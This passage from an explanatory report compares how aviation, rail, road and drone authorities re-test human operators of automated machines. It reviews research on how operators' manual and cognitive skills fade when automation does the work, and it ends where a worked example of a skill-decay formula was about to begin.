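After approving a machine, authorities seldom re-check their assumptions about its operators as a group, but they do re-test individual operators. Airline pilots take a test or a simulator course every six to 12 months. Train drivers in Europe and the United States take a test about every three years, but most car drivers never take a second driving test.

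### Proficiency checks for US airline pilots

A proficiency check is a periodic test that an operator must pass to keep working. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US federal regulations, an airline captain must have passed one within the preceding 12 calendar months in the type of aircraft they fly. The captain must also have passed another check or completed an approved simulator course within the preceding six months.

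The intervals are longer for other pilots, who need a check or a simulator course every 12 months. Every 24 months they also need a check or "line-oriented" training, in which a crew flies a simulated airline trip from start to finish. Training can replace the check each time, so the rule doesn't seem to require a first officer to pass another formal check after qualifying, although an airline can require one.

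An FAA inspector or a check pilot (a senior pilot who examines others) conducts the test. If the pilot gets a manoeuvre wrong, the examiner may give some training on the spot and have the pilot try again. A pilot who still can't do it may not fly for the airline until passing a complete check.

The FAA enforces these intervals. In June 2026, it proposed a $104,000 fine against the company Private Jets, according to ARSA. The FAA alleges that one of the company's employees flew several flights in April 2025 without having passed the required tests in the previous 12 months.

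Captains must also pass a line check every 12 months, in which a check pilot watches them on at least one flight over a typical part of the airline's network. The US rule does not require this of first officers.

Many large US airlines use a different scheme, the Advanced Qualification Program, in which the FAA approves a company's own cycle of training and testing. The cycle can last up to 24 months at first, and the FAA may later extend it to 36.

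### How much of the US check do pilots fly by hand?

CustomsMobile's *Appendix F to Part 121* lists the contents of the proficiency check and specifies manual control for only one item. With a simulated engine failure, the pilot must hand-fly an approach using the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft to the runway with radio beams. The check also includes a normal approach on the same system and two approaches with less precise guidance, but the appendix doesn't state whether the autopilot may fly those.

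Some other items are hard to do except by hand. Captains make steep turns at 45 degrees of bank, and all pilots recover from the first signs of a stall in three configurations. But the examiner may waive the steep turns and two of the three stall recoveries for a pilot already qualified on the aircraft.

Under the eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots*, every airline pilot must practise certain manoeuvres in an advanced simulator at least every 24 months. These include slow flight, flight without a reliable airspeed reading, and an instrument departure and arrival, all flown by hand, as well as recovery from full stalls with an instructor's guidance. An airline can often substitute a proficiency check for recurrent flight training, but not for this part of it. The eCFR's general training rule requires recurrent training to keep each pilot "currently proficient", but the section on these manoeuvres sets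 no separate test or pass mark.

US airline pilots practise ordinary hand flying every two years, while the test concentrates on hand flying with an engine out. This is defensible because an approach on one engine is harder than an approach on two, so a pilot who manages the first can probably manage the second. The test is weaker evidence that a pilot can take over at cruising altitude, where the aircraft handles differently and the crew may not know why the autopilot disconnected.

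A rule for smaller operations tests manual flying more directly. Some US charter captains are allowed to use an autopilot in place of a co-pilot. According to the eCFR, these captains must show in their instrument proficiency check that they can fly competently, handle the radio and follow complex air traffic instructions both with and without the autopilot. The autopilot part of the check is due every 12 months.

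### Checks in Europe

European airline pilots take two kinds of proficiency check. One renews the pilot's type rating, which lasts a year. The other is part of the airline's own programme and is called an "operator proficiency check", because aviation law uses "operator" to mean the airline.

Britain kept the airline check from EU law. The UK CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* makes the check valid for six months, with an exception for seasonal flying in small aircraft. An earlier version of the rule in the CAA's library requires pilots to take the check as part of a normal crew and show competence in normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. Airlines usually combine every second check with the renewal of the type rating. Every pilot, not just the captain, must also pass a line check every 12 months.

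According to the UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, line checks and recent experience are meant to show that pilots can work efficiently in normal conditions, while the other checks mainly prepare them for abnormal ones. Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, the training programme should cover all major system failures over a three-year period, so a pilot might practise the response to a particular failure only once in that time.

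The content of the type rating check appears in a long table in the EU's pilot licensing rules on EUR-Lex. At every check, pilots of large airliners must:

- deal with an engine failure during take-off, in a simulator
- fly an approach by hand with one engine out
- fly a go-around (an abandoned landing) by hand with one engine out
- land with one engine out
- handle at least three abnormal system conditions and three emergencies from a list

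The table also includes an approach flown by hand without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. This is probably the most direct test of manual flying in normal conditions, but it is compulsory only in the skill test, when the pilot first qualifies on the aircraft type, and the examiner can leave it out of later checks. The table lists general manual flying, including steep turns and visual approaches, as training and not as a compulsory test item.

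Both systems require some hand flying in the recurrent check, nearly all of it with a failed engine. EU rules also let an airline with an approved "evidence-based training" programme assess its pilots against a set of competencies instead. The UK CAA's *Pilot training review* (2017) describes this as a way for airlines to base training on the problems that arise in their own operations. An airline that adopts it for only part of its programme must still conduct the ordinary type-rating checks.

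EU rules set a separate timetable for testing pilots' language ability. Pilots at the lowest acceptable level must be reassessed every four years, and those at the next level up every six years. Pilots at expert level never have to repeat the language test, but even the most skilled pilots have to go back to the simulator.

### Three landings in 90 days

A recency rule requires an operator to have done a task a set number of times within a recent period. Under the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and three landings in the preceding 90 days, in the type of aircraft they will fly. That is about 12 landings a year, which a short-haul pilot might make in two weeks.

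Long-haul pilots can struggle to reach three landings, because a crew of three or four shares one landing on each long flight. The recency rule lets them make up the number in a simulator. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, this has always been routine for relief pilots on international routes. During the pandemic, many domestic pilots had to do it too.

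A pilot whose recency has lapsed must make three take-offs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. One take-off must include the failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limit the airline may use. The check pilot can ask for extra manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient. This is stricter than the routine requirement, which sets no conditions on how well the pilot lands.

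The airline rule doesn't require pilots to fly by hand. Airline pilots almost always take off manually, but many airliners can land themselves, and the rule's wording doesn't exclude automatic landings. The recency rule for US commuter and charter captains, the eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, counts only landings the pilot made "as the sole manipulator of the flight controls". The general rule for captains in CustomsMobile's *§ 61.57* uses the same phrase. That wording comes closer to requiring hand flying, although its main purpose may be to stop two pilots from claiming the same landing.

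EU rules require a pilot to make three take-offs, approaches and landings in 90 days "as a pilot flying". In airline usage, the pilot flying is responsible for the flight path but may be using the autopilot. An airline can extend the period to 120 days if the pilot flies under the supervision of an instructor or examiner. Otherwise, the pilot needs a training flight, which can be in a simulator.

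A separate rule covers cruise relief co-pilots, who take over from the co-pilot only during the cruise, above about 20,000 feet. They can stay current with three flights in that role in 90 days, even if they have not landed an aircraft in that time. This is reasonable for their job, but it gives them little practice for landing the aircraft if both other pilots fall ill.

### Train drivers in Europe

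Under EU Directive 2007/59/EC, a train driver on the main network needs both a licence and a certificate. The national authority issues the licence, which belongs to the driver and lasts ten years. To keep it, the driver must pass a medical examination of eyesight, hearing and general fitness at least every three years up to the age of 55 and every year after that.

The company issues the certificate, which lists the lines and types of train the driver may drive, and must test the driver's knowledge of both at least every three years. If the driver has been away from a route for more than a year, the company must test knowledge of that route again. Drivers who work in a foreign language take language tests on much the same schedule. Companies set the intervals through their safety management systems and may test more often.

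The directive's list of rolling-stock skills includes braking to slow and stop a train, so an examiner could reasonably ask a driver to demonstrate it. But the minimum intervals between tests are the same for a driver who brakes by hand at every station and one who leaves braking to the automatic system. The rule about absence doesn't distinguish between them either, because a driver who has spent a year on a route watching the automation has not been absent from it.

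### Locomotive engineers in the United States

In the United States, each railway certifies its own train drivers, called locomotive engineers, under part 240 of the federal railway rules, following a programme it submits to the Federal Railroad Administration. A certificate lasts no more than 36 months. Before renewing it, the railway must test the engineer's eyesight, hearing, knowledge of the operating rules and skill at handling a train. The skill test can take place on a real train or in a suitable simulator. The railway also reviews the engineer's safety record, including drink- or drug-driving offences in a car.

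Between renewals, a supervisor must observe each engineer at least once a year, either by riding in the cab or by studying a recording of the engineer's driving. The railway must also conduct at least one unannounced test of rule compliance each year. An engineer can lose the certificate at any time for certain violations, such as passing a stop signal without permission or exceeding the speed limit by 10 mph or more. For a first violation, the engineer normally loses it for 30 days.

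This is a closer look at actual driving than the European minimum requires, and the recording is useful because it captures an ordinary trip. However, the observation rule does not appear to require the engineer to drive by hand. Many American freight locomotives have software that works the throttle and brakes to save fuel, so a supervisor might see a smooth trip that the software largely drove. The FRA's requirement for regular manual driving, described in the section on railways, applies to trains that run fully automatically under positive train control.

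### When a railway certification lapses in New South Wales

"Safeworking" is the Australian term for the rules and procedures that keep trains apart and protect people on the track. SafeTracks' *Reassessment of Safeworking Competency* (2026), a guide for the New South Wales network, requires anyone certified in safeworking to be recertified within two years of their last assessment. If they miss the deadline, their certification lapses and they may not do any safeworking until they pass a reassessment.

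A person who returns within 90 days can take the normal reassessment. After that, they must pass either the assessment for new entrants or a special one of the same standard that takes account of their earlier experience. After a long gap, the employer may also require retraining. Managers are supposed to arrange early assessments for staff about to go on long leave.

The guide treats a long lapse as a reason to doubt that the person still meets the original standard. But the lapse starts at the last assessment, not the last time the person did the work, so somebody who passed and then spent 23 months at a desk would still be certified. Because the assessment concerns the network's rules and procedures, it also would not show whether a train driver had lost the feel for braking.

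### Why car drivers hardly ever take a second test

In most countries, a car driver takes a practical test once. Someone who passes at 18 and drives until 80 may go 62 years without another. A licence can expire, but renewal usually requires a new photograph, a fee and perhaps an eye test. Drivers keep the right to drive even if they haven't driven for decades.

The EU revised its driving licence rules in October 2025. Under Directive (EU) 2025/2205, car and motorcycle licences will normally be valid for 15 years, or ten in countries where the licence also serves as an identity card. Lorry and bus licences will be valid for five years. Applicants for a first licence or a renewal must have a medical examination, although countries may let car drivers fill in a self-assessment of their health instead. Governments must write the directive into national law by November 2028 and apply it from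 November 2029.

The directive does not require drivers to repeat the driving test. It adds driver assistance systems to what learners must know, so someone who qualifies in 2030 will have studied them, but someone who qualified in 1990 will not have to, even if their car has the same systems.

In the EU, professional lorry and bus drivers must complete 35 hours of training every five years, but they do not have to pass an exam at the end. A driver who uses an automated lane-keeping system on a motorway needs no qualification beyond an ordinary licence.

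### Rules for older drivers

Some authorities re-test drivers above a certain age. In New South Wales, drivers need an annual medical review from age 75. From 85, they must also pass an on-road assessment every two years unless they accept a licence that limits where they can drive. Since 2022, Japan has required drivers aged 75 or over to pass a practical test at renewal if they have committed certain traffic offences in the previous three years.

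Illinois has long been the only US state to require a road test based on age. In July 2026 it raised the starting age from 79 to 87. Britain has no such test, but drivers there renew their licences every three years from 70 and declare that they are fit to drive. In January 2026 the government began consulting on compulsory eye tests for this group. The new EU directive lets countries shorten the validity of licences from 65 so they can require more frequent medical checks or refresher courses.

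All of these rules use age as a sign of possible decline. None of them would cover a healthy 40-year-old whose car has done most of the driving for ten years. Japan's rule is the most interesting for drift because it combines age with evidence of how the person drives.

### Safety drivers, remote operators and drone pilots

The rules for people who supervise automated vehicles mostly cover what they need to start the job. California's long-standing rules for test drivers, who sit in an automated car during trials and take over if necessary, require a clean enough driving record and completion of the company's training programme. The training must include practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The company decides whether to re-test drivers later. Germany's 2022 ordinance on driverless vehicles requires remote supervisors to have a technical qualification and a driving licence.

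Remote drone pilots' qualifications have clearer expiry dates. For lower-risk drone flights in Britain, the CAA's *UAS.OPEN.070 Duration and validity of the remote pilot online theoretical competency* makes both the basic online qualification and the more advanced certificate valid for five years. Before expiry, pilots can renew by demonstrating competence again or taking refresher training. After expiry, they must demonstrate competence again. In the United States, pilots of small commercial drones must complete online training every 24 months. Since 2021, this has replaced retaking the knowledge test.

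As in New South Wales, renewal is harder once the qualification has lapsed. However, the British refresher covers theory and the American training covers rules and hazards, so a drone pilot who has relied on automatic flight for five years can renew without showing that they can still fly by hand.

### Requalifying the simulator

Many of these checks take place in flight simulators, which can also drift. If a simulator's controls became lighter than the real aircraft's, pilots could pass the check and then be surprised in flight. According to CustomsMobile, US rules allow airlines to use a Level B simulator, the second lowest of four grades, for recent experience and for most landings in a proficiency check. Authorities therefore have to approve the simulator too.

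*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) updates the EU's simulator rules, with most changes applying from 30 April 2028. Like an aircraft's type certificate, a simulator's certificate has no end date, but the authority must evaluate the simulator every year. It can extend this interval to up to 36 months under certain conditions. Between evaluations, the company must run every test in a master guide that the authority approved when it first qualified the simulator. The tests compare the simulator with data from the real aircraft, including its flight tests.

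If the authority finds a fault, it normally gives the company up to 30 days to correct it. The authority must limit, suspend or revoke the certificate if the simulator fails to meet its standard in a way that harms training or testing. For manual flying, the new rules also require controls whose forces change with the flight conditions, as they do in an aircraft.

The United States has a similar system under part 60 of its aviation rules. According to ARSA, the FAA asked for comments in June 2026 on the paperwork for the "initial and continuing qualification" of simulators. Companies must also run a functional check on a simulator in the 24 hours before using it.

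Flight simulators are compared each year with a recorded baseline to detect drift, but the rules on pilots' checks require only that each pilot meet the standard on the day of the check.

### What expires for the machine and for its operator

The table compares the main arrangements. Its last column asks whether the operator's periodic check covers the work that automation normally does.

| Sector | What expires for the machine | What expires for the operator | Does the check cover the automated task? |
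|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners, US | Type certificate: nothing. Structure: limit of validity in flights or hours | Captain's check: 12 months, plus a check or course every 6. Others: check or course every 12 and 24 months. Recency: 90 days | Partly. One approach by hand with an engine out; ordinary hand flying is in training |
| Airliners, EU | Type certificate: nothing. Airworthiness review: 1 year, extendable twice | Type rating: 1 year. Airline's check: 6 months. Line check: 12 months. Recency: 90 days | Partly. Approach and go-around by hand with an engine out |
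| Main-line trains, EU | Vehicle authorisation: nothing. Company's certificate: 5 years | Licence: 10 years. Route and train knowledge: 3 years | Not necessarily. No set amount of manual driving |
| Main-line trains, US | Approval of a train control type: 5 years, then usually indefinite | Certificate: 36 months, with yearly observation | Usually, but software may be driving during the observation |
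| Cars with a driver, EU | Type approval: usually nothing. Roadworthiness inspection: 2 years after the first | Licence: 15 years under the new directive | No. Renewal involves no driving test |
| Driverless vehicles, EU | Manufacturer's safety management certificate: 3 years | Remote operator: no fixed period in the vehicle approval rules | No. Remote operators may not drive the vehicle |
| Lower-risk drones, UK | No airworthiness certificate to expire | Pilot's competency: 5 years | No. Refresher training covers theory |

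## How fast do operators' skills fade when automation does the work?

Automation usually takes over the routine part of a job first, and routine work is how most people keep their skills. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators then spend most of their time watching the machine, and they have to take over when it fails. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

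Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator moves the output to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust a control and when. A former expert who has only been monitoring may therefore handle the plant like a novice. A takeover also usually means something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than in routine operation.

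Taking over from automation also requires thinking skills, because the operator has to work out what has failed. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. In manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to act within seconds doesn't have time to.

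She also reported a concern that the next generation of operators could not be expected to have the skills of those monitoring automated plants in 1983, who had once run the plants by hand. If she was right, an approval could look sound for its first 20 years and weaken as the older operators retired.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training. The first section's formula allowed for the chance of recovering from each handover (r) to fall as handovers (λ) become rarer. Bainbridge did not measure how fast an expert's skills decline, but other researchers have tried to, mostly with pilots.

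### Skills that people stop using completely

Psychologists have studied skill loss since the early twentieth century. In a typical experiment, they train people to a set standard, test them, and test them again after a period without practice. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) collected 189 such results from 53 articles and measured each loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average trainee down to a score that about five in six trainees had beaten just after training.

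Across 178 results, the average loss was about 0.95 standard deviations. The table breaks this down by the length of the gap.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
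| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

The table shows larger losses at two weeks than at two months, then another rise, because different experiments used different tasks and some rows contain very few results. Longer gaps tend to go with larger losses, but the table doesn't give a reliable rate.

The kind of task made a clearer difference. People lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. Emergencies usually differ from training, and people also did much worse when researchers tested them in conditions unlike their training, although only four results support this.

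*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) had far more data, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, the loss of skill grew by about 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about six and a half months when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. These figures cover only skills that involve movement, so they don't apply to diagnosing a fault. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation that preceded the review, excluded tests in which people only recite a procedure or recognise the right answer.

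The skill losses reported in Arthur and colleagues' 1998 review probably don't apply to a captain with 15,000 flying hours. The review measured the loss of gains from initial training, and people who have practised far beyond that stage tend to forget more slowly. Job training may also last better than laboratory training, which supplied 88% of the review's results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combines 111 results from studies relevant to workplaces. It found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, well under half the figure in the 1998 review, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap after training.

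A bigger problem for certification is that all these people had stopped using the skill, whereas operators of automated machines still watch the task being done and sometimes do it themselves.

### Airline pilots in a 747 simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 623 of them in the previous year. All said they had thoroughly practised flying without automation during their initial training. Only two still practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off, and none practised navigating without the flight management computer.

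The pilots flew into Memphis, an airport that most had never used. The autopilot flew some of the runs. On the others the pilots flew by hand, either following the flight director or using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot was more than 10 knots off the assigned speed, more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude, or so far off course that the indicator reached the end of its scale.

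The pilots flew fairly well by hand. On arrivals flown from the basic instruments, they made one course error, seven speed errors and five altitude errors, each out of 48 opportunities. With the autopilot on, they made zero, four and one, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse in the missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and must quickly climb, turn and reconfigure the aircraft. Flying it by hand, they missed the assigned speed in 14 of 64 cases.

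The researchers then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate with radio beacons. Only one of the 16 flew the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four did not descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Nearly all of them remembered how to tune the equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next, which the computer normally keeps track of for them.

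Finally, the researchers disabled the warning system that identifies instrument faults and introduced three faults. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit worked. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew the aircraft close enough to a stall to set off the stick shaker. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the stick shaker at least four times, and one did so 13 times. The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed also faced misleading readings and a stick shaker, while MCAS pushed the nose down.

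### Did the automation cause these mistakes?

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were wandering 20% of the time when the autopilot flew and 7% of the time when they flew from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills in practice if they use the time automation gives them to follow the flight closely, but lose them if they "set it and forget it".

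Years of inattention could plausibly explain the pilots' errors, but 16 volunteers are too few to settle the question. Pilots who daydream in a simulator may be less careful in general, which could explain their errors instead. The researchers also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so some errors may reflect things they never did well. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument faults in recurrent training did no better than the others.

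The difference between hand-flying and thinking skills has better support, because it also appeared in earlier work with a different design. Casner and colleagues describe an experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, published in 1971, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their recall of procedures and awareness of the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. Arthur and colleagues also found, across many kinds of task, that thinking skills fade more than physical ones.

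### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

Other researchers have found more loss in hand-flying. Michael Gillen, a US airline captain, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation or a map display (*Diminishing Skills?*, 2010). A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Average grades ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to below 2.4 for holding patterns. Beforehand, all 30 pilots had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach in this way.

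In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly one instrument approach by hand without the flight director. They grouped the pilots by rank and by whether they flew short-haul or long-haul. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately, and the type of flying predicted accuracy better than any other factor tested. Recent practice mattered more than years since flight school or total flying hours.

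In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the first officers about 3,400, but in the previous 30 days the captains had averaged 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6. Even so, the captains had made more landings in a month than the recency rule requires in three months.

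The pilots flew in the early morning, at the end of a simulated flight to Munich. They had to abandon their first approach, and then the autopilot failed and they flew the second by hand. Licensing rules allow a deviation of one "dot" on the instruments that show the correct path to the runway. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded that limit.

With so few failures, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the expected direction about one time in 20. The recordings of the whole approach are stronger evidence, since the captains deviated much more on average, both sideways and vertically. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a simulator of a much heavier aircraft, the Airbus A340. The researchers argue that the two Airbus types handle alike and that pilots must meet the same limits in both. Even so, the study can't fully separate the effect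 of practice from the effects of age and aircraft.

### Why the studies disagree about hand-flying

Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were mostly intact, and Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that they erode. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. In their 747 study, Casner and colleagues counted a course error on an approach only when the indicator reached the end of its scale, usually two dots. Haslbeck and colleagues recorded the whole approach and set the limit at one dot, so a pilot who drifted a dot and a half would have failed their test but passed Casner's.

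The studies also differed in their tasks and in how they recruited pilots. Casner's team spread the hand-flying over three phases of flight and surveyed the pilots about how often they practised it before they entered the simulator. The Munich pilots lost their autopilot in the early morning, just after an abandoned landing. Their airline put the experiment on their work schedule. Haslbeck and colleagues wanted to avoid volunteers because highly skilled pilots are more likely to come forward. Casner's team used paid volunteers.

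The studies also made different comparisons. Casner's team compared each pilot's flying with and without automation, and had no group of pilots who often flew by hand. The German team compared pilots who had little practice with pilots who had plenty. Long-haul pilots could be clearly worse than short-haul pilots and still avoid gross errors, and most of the 27 long-haul captains did stay within the limit.

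Gillen's results are harder to reconcile with the other findings, since he found no significant difference between pilots of large long-haul aircraft and pilots of smaller ones. His grades were coarser than a recording of the flight path, and with 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, he could easily have missed a moderate difference. Short-haul pilots who land often may also still rarely do so without the flight director.

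### Pilots who forget how to use the automation

For *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), a study done for the FAA, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues at the aerospace company Honeywell compared three groups of eight pilots. One group met the recency rule, one had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and one had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Half of each group flew an Airbus A320 simulator and half a Boeing 737 simulator, from Phoenix to Los Angeles in seven stages, and the researchers analysed what the pilots did and said. Eleven of the 16 pilots who had been away from flying repeated the flight about five months later.

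Knowledge of how to use the automation seemed to fade most. Pilots who had been away often knew what information they wanted but couldn't find the right page in the flight management system. Those away for more than a year were more likely to engage the wrong automatic mode. They remembered the general principles of how the aircraft flies, the normal profile of a flight and local details such as the terrain around Phoenix.

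Pilots who had been away were also slower to collect and combine information. When air traffic control asked them to climb faster, they took five to eight seconds longer to act. Some lowered the landing gear and flaps late on the approach, and two of those forgot to call for the landing checklist. In the repeat test, five pilots accepted the request to climb faster, and three of them miscalculated the required rate. Ten of the 11 still flew a stable approach, and the other recognised the problem and went around.

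Not every gap in skill came from time away. Half of the 24 pilots, spread across all three groups, entered a holding pattern into the computer incorrectly. Without the current pilots for comparison, the researchers might have blamed skill fade. They acknowledge that, with only eight pilots in each group, some of the differences they found may be due to chance. They also paused the flight to question the pilots, which may have affected their flying, and did not include any system failures.

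The study measures the effect of absence, not of automation, but it adds a problem that Bainbridge's argument mostly leaves out. To take over safely, a pilot needs to know what the automation was doing, and keeping up that knowledge takes practice too. Even when the system stays the same, a pilot returning from a year's leave may have to search for the right menu.

The pandemic gave many pilots a long break at the same time, with about 71% fewer flights than normal in May 2020. General Aviation News (2021) reported that Rajee Olaganathan, of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, found a 50% increase in pilot errors after the 2020 shutdown. The increase is weak evidence about skill fade, because airlines also had disrupted schedules, aircraft coming out of storage and staff under unusual stress, any of which could lead to errors.

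### Why some people lose more than others

An average can hide large differences between operators, and the weak performers matter most for the accident rate. In the Munich study, the captains varied much more than the first officers, who were consistently good. Among the captains, 26% exceeded the one-dot limit, against 7% of the first officers, although the average captain's largest deviations were still inside it. These figures show how a modest decline in the average can go with a large rise in failures, but they are not values of 1 − r, because a deviation of more than one dot isn't an accident.

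Several captains were outside the limit even though they had more than four times the first officers' flying hours. Age may partly explain this, but Haslbeck and colleagues cite research that found no strong decline with age in experienced airline pilots' landing skills.

How well people originally learned the skill probably matters too. Casner and colleagues warn that their results assume pilots once mastered flying by hand, and that changes in training could invalidate those results. Their pilots had done 73% of their flying in aircraft with a flight management computer, so they had flown thousands of hours without one. Newer pilots may have almost no such experience. If so, the 747 results may be too optimistic about the pilots who will fly the same aircraft in 2040.

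People are also poor judges of how much skill they have lost. Gillen's pilots were confident but performed below the licence standard. One of the Honeywell pilots, back after more than a year away, realised that they "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance". An airline that relied on pilots to ask for extra practice would probably miss some of those who needed it most.

### Train drivers

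There is much less evidence about train drivers. Railways number their grades of automation. At grade 2, the train accelerates and brakes itself while a driver in the cab supervises. At grade 3, the train has staff on board but no driver in the cab, and at grade 4 it needs no staff on board.

The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), from the EU's rail research programme, Europe's Rail, analysed how Swedish drivers' work would change at grade 2. It found that drivers would do more monitoring and face more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. This was a desk study, so it shows that specialists expect skills to fade but doesn't measure how much they do.

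The experiments mostly concern alertness, which a driver may recover with a night's sleep, unlike a lost feel for braking. Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), in *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation*, put 26 train drivers in a simulator for two hours, driving by hand or supervising the automation, and found a significant build-up of fatigue. A paper from the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) describes early results in which people working at grades 3 and 4 were less tired than drivers at grade 2 and seemed to react faster to critical signals. That would fit Bainbridge's view that people find it particularly hard to watch a reliable machine.

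None of these studies measured whether drivers can still stop a train accurately by hand after years of automatic operation. Washington's Metro, which recently returned to automatic operation, could provide some data. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission already separates manual overruns from automatic ones. If Metro also recorded the number of manual stops, a rise in overruns per manual stop over the next few years would be a fairly direct sign of skill fade.

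### Car drivers

The evidence on car drivers is even thinner, and much of it is indirect. The takeover experiments described earlier mostly tested people who still regularly drove by hand.

Haslbeck and colleagues quote a 1991 study by Duncan, Williams and Brown, who tested motorists in real cars and warned against assuming that experienced drivers are still adequately skilled just because they once were. Tatel cites research in which motorcyclists who had taken a break from riding performed worse than those who had kept riding. Returning riders were also less likely than other riders to take a training course.

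Unlike motorcyclists who give up riding, drivers with automated lane-keeping still get some practice. They park, turn and drive through towns by hand, so their basic control of the car is likely to last. Skills they use mainly on motorways, such as merging or braking hard from high speed, seem more at risk. Researchers could test this by giving the same manual driving task to people who have used motorway automation for several years and to similar people who haven't. They would have to account for the possibility that people who buy these cars drove differently to begin with.

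### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

Medicine has some field evidence comparing people's performance before and after they began using automation, and the results are mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, describes a 2025 Lancet study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use and found no significant loss. The experienced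 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI use and 27.2% after it.

### Is there a single rate?

When people completely stop using a newly learned movement skill, they lose half of the gain in roughly 6 to 13 months. For operators who keep working alongside automation, the studies measure the skill gap at only one time, so they don't show when it developed. The Munich captains had finished flight school about 25 years earlier, and their loss could have built up over two decades or appeared within months of moving to long-haul flying.

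Haslbeck and Hoermann's result makes the shorter period more likely. Recent practice predicted manual skill better than years since flight school, which should be a good predictor if skill faded steadily over a career. An operator's manual skill therefore seems to settle at a level that depends on how much they currently practise. Some of it may also come back quickly, since the Honeywell pilots who had been away remembered more as the simulated flight went on.

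For a safety case, this means r could change faster than the age of the workforce suggests. If an airline told its pilots to use the autopilot whenever possible, their hand-flying might decline within months or a few years, long before a new generation replaced them. Changing the policy back might reverse much of the loss about as quickly, provided the pilots had already mastered hand-flying.

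## How often should operators be re-tested, and does re-testing keep them competent?

The right interval between tests depends on how fast operators lose a skill and how much of it a test gives back. The first section put the accident rate at λ(1 − r), where λ is how often the machine hands over control and r is the operator's chance of recovering. That formula kept r constant. A simple way to let it fade is

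r(t) = m + (r0 − m)e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the operator last practised the emergency, r0 is the chance of recovery straight after practice, and m is the level that chance falls towards without further practice. The constant τ (tau) sets how fast it falls, and after a time τ it has fallen by about 63% of the difference between r0 and m.

### A worked example

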